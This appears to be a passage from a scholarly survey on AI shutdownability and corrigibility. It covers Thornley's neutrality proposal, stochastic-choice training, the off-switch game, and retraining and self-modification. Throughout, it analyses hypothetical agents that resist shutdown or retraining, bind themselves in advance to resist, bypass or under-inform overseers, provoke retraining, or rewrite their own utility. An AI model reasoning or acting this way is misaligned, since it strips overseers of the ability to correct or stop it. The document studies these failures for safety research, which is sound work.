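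So the agent isn't misjudging its own interests when it picks Allow, and its choice is coherent to that extent. But the user may well prefer the agent to have a long, productive career rather than a short one, and the reply doesn't address that preference. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. If the agent chooses Work, it earns $1 honestly and has a 99% chance of earning another $100. If it chooses Steal, it gets $2 but has only a 1% chance of the $100.

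| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Sum under Neutrality+ | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 101 | 102 | 100 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 104 | 3 |

The agent steals, gaining a dollar at each length but losing the user $97 on average. As with the tax-dodger, the loss comes from ignoring the change in probability.

Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but points out that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and this one at least lets them shut it down. They can then retrain it to count theft as bad, for instance by lowering the value of Steal in the first period from 2 to 0, after which it will choose Work. He argues that developers need to get only POST right on the first attempt, and can then adjust the agent's other preferences as many times as they like. This is a good answer when the agent steals a dollar, but it is less persuasive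 if the agent's first reckless act does irreversible damage.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the agent's goals. Thornley describes POST as a third line of defense, for agents that developers have failed both to align and to make reliably averse to resisting shutdown. When the paperclip-maker chooses Allow, it loses 0.6 of a paperclip, but people who wanted to stop it lose nothing. If an agent's goals are good, the same indifference wastes opportunities. Under Neutrality+, the agent gives up the benefits of running longer in both cases, because Neutrality+ applies whether its goals are good or bad.

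### Very unlikely survival

Hudson raises another objection, about tiny probabilities of surviving a shutdown order. Suppose the overseers have ordered the paperclip-maker to shut down, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the order will fail (the figures in this example are not Hudson's). The agent has time either to finish one paperclip or to set aside materials that will let it make three if the order fails, but not both.

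| | Order works | Order fails | Sum under Neutrality+ | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prepare | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.000003 |

Under Neutrality+, the agent prepares in case the shutdown order fails. Preparing doesn't make the order any more likely to fail, so it isn't resistance in Thornley's sense. But the agent is spending its last moments on a future that almost certainly won't happen, and overseers might not want it to set aside resources for that future.

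Thornley doesn't reply directly to this objection. He might adjust the exchange rate so that gains in long careers count for less, but any rate that stops the agent preparing after the order will also stop it investing beforehand. Prepare loses the agent one paperclip in a short career and gains it two in a long one, so to stop it preparing, a paperclip in a long career would have to be worth less than half as much as one in a short career. These payoffs are the same as those of Exploit and Invest, with paperclips in place of dollars. Since Neutrality+ ignores the probabilities of the two lengths, an agent that invests when it has a 99% chance of continuing must also invest when it has one chance in a million.

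Defining shutdown as the receipt of a signal might help. Once the signal arrives, the career's length is settled, and whether the agent keeps running becomes ordinary uncertainty within that length. The agent would then compare 1 paperclip with an expected 0.000003 and finish its paperclip. But it would also have a preference between obeying and disobeying the signal, since both would belong to careers of the same length. If it could give up its last paperclip for a 90% chance of disobeying and making two more, it would compare 1 with an expected 1.8 and disobey. Developers would need another way to make it stop when the signal arrived.

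### When the length of a career is evidence

An agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores how likely each career length is, but it can still treat the length as evidence about its other prospects. Suppose the paperclip-maker would take surviving after resistance as evidence that it was powerful, and would then expect to make ten paperclips in the second period. Thornley calls this act Resist*, and it gives no paperclips if shutdown comes early and ten if it comes late. Allow still gives one and three, so neither act is better at both lengths and neutrality doesn't decide between them. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares the totals, 1 + 3 = 4 for Allow and 0 + 10 = 10 for Resist*, and resists.

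Thornley expects such an agent to make only token attempts to resist shutdown. If surviving a serious attempt to resist shows that the agent is powerful, then surviving a token attempt is even stronger evidence. In his example, the agent prefers the token attempt because it gives eleven paperclips if shutdown comes late, but that attempt raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects the evidence to matter less as the agent learns its own abilities, while the drawbacks of resisting remain. Overseers can add to those drawbacks, for instance by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

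The agent can also manage the news, much as the compensated agent did. In Thornley's example, an agent expects to earn $2, and a coin toss decides whether it can earn $3 more in a final period. If it can't, it will run for the final period. If it can, there is an 80% chance that its overseers will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf if the extra $3 was available, reducing the chance of shutdown in that case to 20%.

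| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown, average | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build the robot, free | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build the robot, for $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot makes late shutdown more likely only when there is money to earn, so it raises the average earnings for long careers. The agent builds the robot if it is free, and on these figures would pay up to about 42 cents for it.

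If the agent waited until after the toss, it would refuse to pay anything to resist, because it would already know how much it could earn in the final period and surviving would no longer be evidence that it could earn more. It is therefore willing to pay before the toss to bind itself to something it would refuse to do afterwards. Its preferences violate Independence, a standard axiom under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a preference between them. Thornley acknowledges this and notes that an agent might change its own preferences to avoid exploitation. His reply to the windshield objection doesn't address this problem, which arises even though the agent has no preference between careers of different lengths.

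Thornley thinks managing the news is unlikely to cause serious trouble, because an agent has to be able to bind itself in advance, and doing so will usually take some resources. A neutral agent will also choose the way that takes the fewest resources, even if that makes it almost certain that the overseers will notice and shut it down. In one version of the case, the agent builds the robot openly because this saves half a dollar, even though it raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. These expectations are reasonable, but a capable agent might find a way to bind itself that takes few resources and is also hard to see, such as a few lines of code.

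### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Developers can't produce a POST-agent simply by rewarding an agent for its work. In the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where the agent can always tell what situation it is in, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. An agent that learns this policy will always choose the same trajectory length. Thornley and four colleagues tested a solution in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). It gives the agent less reward for choosing a length it has already chosen, and hides its earlier choices from it. The reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

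An invented example shows why this encourages randomness. Suppose an agent does equally good work in two runs, each of which can be short or long. It earns 1 for each run, except that repeating the same length earns only 0.9 the second time. Always choosing the long run earns 1.9. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember what it chose before. If it chooses the long run with probability p, it earns an average of

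2 − 0.1 · [p² + (1 − p)²]

which is highest at p = 0.5, where it earns 1.95. The agent does best by tossing a coin.

Thornley says the method worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents. *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs*, a later paper by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), extends the work to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and to language models. In its grid-world experiments, as Thorstad describes them, an agent moves around a small grid with walls, collecting coins in a limited number of steps. It can lengthen the game by moving onto a button.

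Cullen and colleagues score each policy in two ways. Neutrality here is a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures.

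Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness hides a loss. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps and both coins in five. An agent that always presses the button and collects both coins scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality. An agent that presses it half the time and collects all it can scores 1 on both measures, but averages only 1.5 coins. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, and calls it a high "safety tax", meaning performance given up for safety. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

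This loss comes from choosing at random, which Thornley doesn't expect his agents to do after deployment. In the grid, pressing the button reliably makes the game longer, so the agent is choosing between careers of different lengths. In the wider world, it should face only same-length lotteries, where it would stop randomizing and ignore how likely each length is. It would still lose whatever it could have gained by giving something up for a longer career, as it does when it chooses Steal over Work.

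The same difference limits what the grid experiments show about safety. An agent that delays the end of the game half the time has learned the lack of preference that POST requires, but it hasn't shown that it would allow shutdown. For that, Thornley's argument also requires the agent to recognize that its real choices are between same-length lotteries, and to refuse to give anything up for a better chance of a longer career. A direct test would offer it a choice like Allow and Resist, where either act could lead to either length and the agent would lose a coin by resisting.

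## Treating the overseer's verdict as information

Thornley's neutral agent knows that it can delay shutdown but won't give anything up to do so. Another kind of agent might not use its influence because it wants to know what its overseer thinks. If it is trying to serve her interests and isn't sure how, her decision to shut it down is evidence that its plan was bad. It would lose that evidence if it interfered.

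### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch first, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the plan and defer to a human, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only she knows how good the plan is for her.

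Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0 (these figures are illustrative). If she always decides correctly, the options are worth:

- Act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers to the human, although it expects her to switch it off 40% of the time and could prevent her from doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

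The states here are "the plan is good" and "the plan is bad", and their probabilities are the same whichever option the robot picks. Act-state independence therefore holds, even though the robot can influence whether the human shuts it down. Her verdict is a signal of the state, and the robot's influence can only make the signal less accurate. Suppose it tries to talk her into approving the plan, and succeeds with probability m whatever the plan is worth. If she otherwise decides correctly, asking her is worth

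6(1 − m) + 2.8m = 6 − 3.2m

At m = 1 the overseer approves everything, so the robot learns nothing by asking her. A verdict that the agent has produced itself carries no information about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning. If lightning stopped the robot at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, so the robot would do better to protect itself and get 2.8. The human also stops it 40% of the time, but only when the plan is bad. The paperclip-maker cared only about the probability of shutdown, but this robot also cares about which plans shutdown prevents.

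### Overseers who make mistakes

If the overseer errs with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−8) = 6 − 9.2e

This falls below 2.8 when e is above about 0.35, and the agent then acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also models an irrational human, who always chooses the worse option. With the same payoffs, the agent would defer only if it was at least 65% confident that the human was rational.

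An agent that is more confident in its plan tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the plan is good | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also derive a formula for the case where the agent's beliefs about the plan's worth U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring then beats the best alternative by

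σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because she is more likely to allow better plans. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

Designers need an agent to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, even though the formula might suggest making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss is greater when the agent has many actions to choose from.

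### When free information is worth having

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces back to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. An agent can either choose an act now or first learn, for free, which of several propositions E is true. Good proved that

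Σ p(E) · max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

where each maximum is over the available acts. After learning E, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen anyway, so it can't expect to do worse.

Suppose the overseer errs one time in five. She approves with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After an approval, the plan is good with probability 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and acting is worth 7.43. After a rejection, that probability is about 0.27 and acting is worth −3.09, so the agent stops. Hearing the verdict first is worth 0.56 × 7.43 = 4.16, compared with 2.8 for acting at once.

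The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization, so that its new probabilities equal its old probabilities given the evidence. Learning must also leave its options and utility function unchanged. Good used Savage's framework, so the theorem also assumes act-state independence. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem can fail under both EDT and CDT if acts and states are correlated. The evidential agent that would give up 0.6 of a paperclip to avoid seeing its shutdown timer is an example.

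In the off-switch game, the agent may influence the verdict as long as it can't influence the plan's worth. Neth mentions a possible exception where proposing a plan changes what the human wants. The agent could then make its plan good by changing her preferences, and the same problem arises when an agent can steer its own retraining.

Good's theorem doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its overseer in particular. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model she is the only source of information about what she wants. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, so that deferring to her is worth 5.08. If the agent could instead disable its switch and rely on a test that errs 5% of the time, that would be worth 5.54. Once the plan has passed the test, the agent is 97% confident that it is good and would defer only to someone who erred less than 3% of the time. So the agent would value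 the overseer's judgment until it found a better source, and would then have a reason to bypass her.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that an agent might not value learning. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could turn out to be misleading. An agent with imprecise probabilities may also avoid evidence. Even an expected utility maximizer may turn down free information if it isn't certain that it will conditionalize. Neth thinks capable agents probably won't be certain of this, since exact conditionalization can require an impractical amount of computation and physical systems can malfunction.

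These points rule out a guarantee, but they needn't make much difference in a typical case. If the agent's only worry is that it might mistake approval for rejection or the reverse, it is in the same position as an agent whose overseer makes errors. With the original payoffs, it would still ask unless it expected to misread the verdict more than about 35% of the time.

Neth's second objection holds even when all the conditions of Good's theorem are met. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

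0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice might mumble, lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers has to accept the overseer's answer, while Good's agent can hear the answer and still choose freely. If the overseer in the earlier example errs 40% of the time, a rejection leaves the plan with an even chance of being good, and acting is then worth 1. An agent free to ignore her would therefore act whatever she said, which is worth 2.8, while deferring is worth 2.32. In this game, the agent stops deferring at exactly the error rate above which it would ignore a rejection.

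Neth agrees that Rob is rational not to defer to an answer he has good reason to distrust, but says that this depends on Rob's initial beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also doesn't think designers can simply build agents that trust every answer, because such agents would do badly at tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

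Neth argues that nobody has shown that failures to defer will be rare, as a defender could also claim, and that even one failure could be irreversible. In Neth's example, a confident agent carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking first, and the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

### What the overseer doesn't know

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. In its example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

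| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has written. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI bypasses the human on legacy code even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

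If the AI tells her which code it has written, she can refuse both harmful combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also show that letting the AI communicate more, though still not everything, can make it defer less.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. Consider a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, it is best for the AI always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, always asking would yield an average of 7/6, but they can get 4/3 if the AI runs one kind of code without asking.

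These results also weaken the claim that an agent has nothing to gain by influencing the verdict. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* identifies three factors that can lead an optimal assistant to interfere with what a human observes. Garber and colleagues find that when the human doesn't consider what the AI's decision to ask reveals, more information can lead her to choose worse. The AI may then have a reason to keep her less informed.

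Garber and colleagues argue that this is a problem even though the AI and the human share a payoff, because the payoff may not capture everything the human wants. According to Nayebi, an agent that puts deference first will defer in the one-round version of this game whether or not it expects to learn anything.

### An agent that already cares

The argument for deference assumes that the agent wants what is good for the overseer, which the paperclip-maker does not. If it can learn nothing from her verdict about how many paperclips its plan will produce, she is no more useful to it than lightning, and it still prefers Resist to Allow by 1.8 to 1.2. It might listen if she knew of a fault in its machinery, but only as advice, which it could take without letting her switch it off.

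Defenders can reply that designers need only make the agent aim at whatever people want, without listing what that is. This would be easier, but it isn't enough if the agent comes to think it knows what they want. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. If its goal is human welfare, it has a reason not to destroy people, but it may still have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal would prefer to defer, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough.

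Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an agent that learns a person's utilities from her choices. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the agent will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about those utilities instead of making a single best guess. They also warn about a common way of training language models, in which people must say which of two answers is better. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may choose differently on different occasions, which makes her look irrational to the agent and gives it less reason to defer.

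### Being asked to shut down

Thorstad uses the idea that a verdict is informative to question the scope of Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons. The theorem concerns agents that prefer either having the button pressed or having it left unpressed. Thorstad says this describes what agents want before anyone has asked them to shut down. He compares them to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but conditional on his owner telling him to drop it, he prefers to drop it.

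Thornstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. If the overseer errs one time in five, the request lowers the agent's probability that the plan is good from 0.6 to 0.27 and the value of continuing from 2.8 to −3.09, so the agent now prefers shutdown. All of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but they no longer imply that the agent will resist shutdown.

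The request also changes the histories that the agent is comparing. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. An agent that respects human preferences could meet this condition when nobody has made a request, but object to tampering once someone has. The condition then fails, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar position formally. If preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, the two utilities add together, and they recover Thornley's result that an agent can't be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. They avoid this result by making the value of shutdown depend on whether the human has asked for it. They also give the request absolute priority over the task, because a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any finite penalty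 for disobeying. They admit that such a preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses Thornley's theorem to argue for catastrophic risk must also show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley argues that full alignment is hard to achieve, but as Thorstad says, an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still heed an urgent warning.

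This is a fair objection to the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it addresses less of the problem of influence. A request can change an agent's beliefs only if the overseer gets to make it, and an agent may be able to prevent that by hiding what it is doing. The agent in the off-switch game has a reason not to hide, because hiding from a reliable overseer would get it 2.8 instead of 6, but the paperclip-maker has no such reason.

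## Retraining that changes the values by which outcomes are judged

Shutdown ends an agent's activity, and the paperclip-maker can judge that outcome by the number of paperclips it has made so far. Retraining leaves the agent running but gives it a different goal. Hudson notes that developers might want to do this because they specified the goal badly, because training instilled the wrong one, or because they have changed their minds. The old and new goals can rank the same outcomes differently, so an agent deciding whether to accept retraining must also choose which goal to judge the outcomes by.

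### One offer, two answers

Suppose an agent expects its results to score 10 by its present goal if it keeps that goal. There is an even chance that its overseers will retrain it to pursue a new goal. If they do, its results would score 4 by the present goal and 10 by the new one. The agent can refuse retraining, but refusing lowers its score by 1.

| | Judged by the present goal | Judged by whichever goal is then in force |
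|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Refuse | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The agent should refuse by the first column and accept by the second, although the probabilities are the same in both. EDT and CDT specify how to weigh the chance of retraining under each act, and a dependency hypothesis could even specify which goal the agent would end up with, but none of these determines which column to use. State-dependent utility does not determine it either, because a single ranking of outcomes still applies throughout.

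An agent built to treat the verdict as fixed would accept, even when it judges outcomes by its present goal. It assumes that retraining has the same probability q whether it accepts or refuses, so it values accepting at 10 − 6q and refusing at 9 − 6q. An agent that knows refusing prevents retraining values refusing at 9 instead, so it refuses whenever q is above 1/6.

An overseer might prefer an agent that judges outcomes by whichever goal is in force, since it accepts correction without any false beliefs. But suppose the new goal is so easy to satisfy that the agent's results would score 20 under it. Accepting correction is worth 15 to the agent, while guaranteed retraining is worth 20. The agent would give up as much as 5 to make sure its overseers retrained it, perhaps by misbehaving.

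### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code has the same choice between goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare three kinds of agent that can change their own policy or utility function at any step. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its current policy will stay the same. A "realistic" agent also judges by its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a change would alter its actions.

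Their model covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, but one can apply the three ways of evaluating the future to the retraining offer:

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 9 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 9 |
| Realistic | 7 | 9 |

The ignorant agent accepts by mistake. It expects 10 because it assumes that after retraining it will go on doing what it does now.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. It then has no reason to play well. At worst, its only aim would be to survive and keep receiving that score, and people might have difficulty stopping it. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and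 not doing so. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents is more encouraging. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. The chess player would foresee that it would win fewer games if it became satisfied with any move, so it would not change its utility function.

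This is desirable only if the original goal is the right one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It may even switch off its own learning if learning works by changing its utility function.

The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This assumption fails when overseers can inspect the agent's goal. If, for example, they would impose a penalty of 3 on any agent that blocked retraining and was found with its old goal, refusing retraining would be worth 6 and the realistic agent would accept it.

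### When the people an AI serves change their minds

The choice between goals also arises when an AI system's goal is to satisfy people whose own preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. A standard process has one reward function. Theirs has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's acts can change θ as well as the situation s, with probabilities

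T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Adding θ to the state would not remove the ambiguity, because it would record which preferences the person had at each moment but not which ones should count.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they occur will always expose him if it plans more than two steps ahead. This seems like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. The right objective therefore can't be determined from the numbers alone.

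They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | How it evaluates what happens | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person starts with | Can lock those preferences in |
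| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Makes the system less capable without removing all influence |
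| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences, none of which may rank the result below doing nothing | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

The two columns for the retraining offer correspond to initial and real-time reward, with the agent's goals in place of a person's preferences. Judging by initial preferences removes the system's direct reason to change them, but the system may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet and an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life, rating it −10 per step, but the assistant will keep encouraging him.

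Shortening a system's planning horizon only sometimes reduces its incentive to change a person's values. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average long-run reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead. A shorter horizon can remove this incentive, but it can also make a system more likely to choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait because it takes that later loss into account.

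ParetoUD's caution is a drawback in an assistant but might suit an overseer. Suppose that whatever the agent achieves with its old goal would score only 4 under the new one. If doing nothing means letting the overseers proceed, it is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 under the new goal, while refusing is worth 4 − 1 = 3. An agent designed this way would accept the retraining, because under the new goal refusing is worse than doing nothing. It also wouldn't provoke its overseers into retraining it, because under the old goal that would be worse than doing nothing.

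### People who expect their values to change

People face choices like this too. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation suits her current values, and police work would frustrate them. But she knows that police work would lead her to value conformity more, and that the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

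Pettigrew rejects three existing ways of handling such cases. According to one, values never really change, only what satisfies them. This works well for someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. He values the pleasure of eating all along, so on Monday he should order chocolate for Friday. But the same view implies that Aneri should join the police however much her values would change, as long as her job then satisfied them better. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to what she cares about now.

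A person could instead defer to preferences about preferences. Someone who doesn't want a child might wish he wanted one, and choose to adopt for that reason. But these higher-order preferences can change along with the ordinary ones, and the same question then arises about them. Even when they stay the same, Pettigrew sees no reason they should always override the preferences they conflict with.

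The remaining proposal treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable, so that a change of values is a change of belief. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and gives joining the army a value of 5. She expects that by 30 she will give it a value of either 8.2 or 1.8, with equal probability. The average is 5, so her present values and her expected future values give the same answer. This agreement depends on the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present probabilities to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Pettigrew finds the assumption that values are objective implausibly strong.

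The agent facing retraining differs from Effie. It scores the retrained result at 4, although it knows that after retraining it would score the same result at 10. If it thought its later judgment was better informed, it would already score the result at 10.

Pettigrew's own answer is to combine the values. He treats the chooser as a collective of selves and gives each one's utilities a weight:

V(a) = Σ P_a(s) · Σ w_i · U_i(s)

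Here P_a(s) is the present probability of state s on the supposition that the person does a. The state specifies the utilities U_i that she has at each time, as well as everything else that matters. The formula therefore allows the choice to affect which values she comes to have. In the retraining example, if the later goal has weight w and the present goal 1 − w, accepting is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × [4(1 − w) + 10w] = 7 + 3w

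and refusing is still worth 9. The agent accepts if w is above 2/3.

This threshold depends on measuring both goals on the same scale. If the designers doubled every score under the new goal, its ranking of outcomes would stay the same, but accepting would be worth 7 + 8w and the threshold would fall to 1/4. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether one can compare utilities between selves. For two artificial reward functions, the conversion rate between their scales may be whatever the designers choose.

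What Pettigrew's rule recommends also depends on how finely one describes the states. He illustrates the problem, which he credits to Hild, with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura would give a biography of the president 3 and a political drama −5, and she is 75% sure it is a biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure it is a drama. Each therefore expects the film to be worth 1. If the only state is "the film is *Washington*", the average utility of going is 1, so they should go. If the states also specify the kind of film, the average is −1 in both states, so they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the same reversal can occur between one person's present and future selves, though he thinks he can answer the objection. Jeffrey's formula avoids the reversal only because it takes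 a single utility function as given.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul adds that people may be unable to find out beforehand what their new values will be like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that someone considering parenthood can't straightforwardly compare having a child with remaining childless, because she doesn't know what having one will be like and the experience will change how she values things. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* questions whether Paul's own version of decision theory leads to this problem. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences a person has before the change. Paul suggests that people can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who they will become.

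### Making the goal a fact to be learned

Even if objective values are implausible for people, designers can build something similar into an agent by defining its goal in terms of a fact outside its control and letting the agent find it out. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies when this works for an agent that acts on what it has learned about its reward function while still learning it.

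A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after any earlier history and action. The agent has a prior over the environments it might be in.

A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend only on the environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

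P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Applied to a learning process, Armstrong and O'Rourke's term "unriggable" means that the agent's policy π can't change the reward function it expects to learn. For every partial history h₀, the sum

Σ P(h | h₀, π) · e(h)

must be the same for all policies, where e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h.

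Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who adopts whatever career goal a parent recommends. The child can ask either parent, and it is easier to succeed as a banker, which is worth 10, than as a doctor, which is worth 1.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom it asks.
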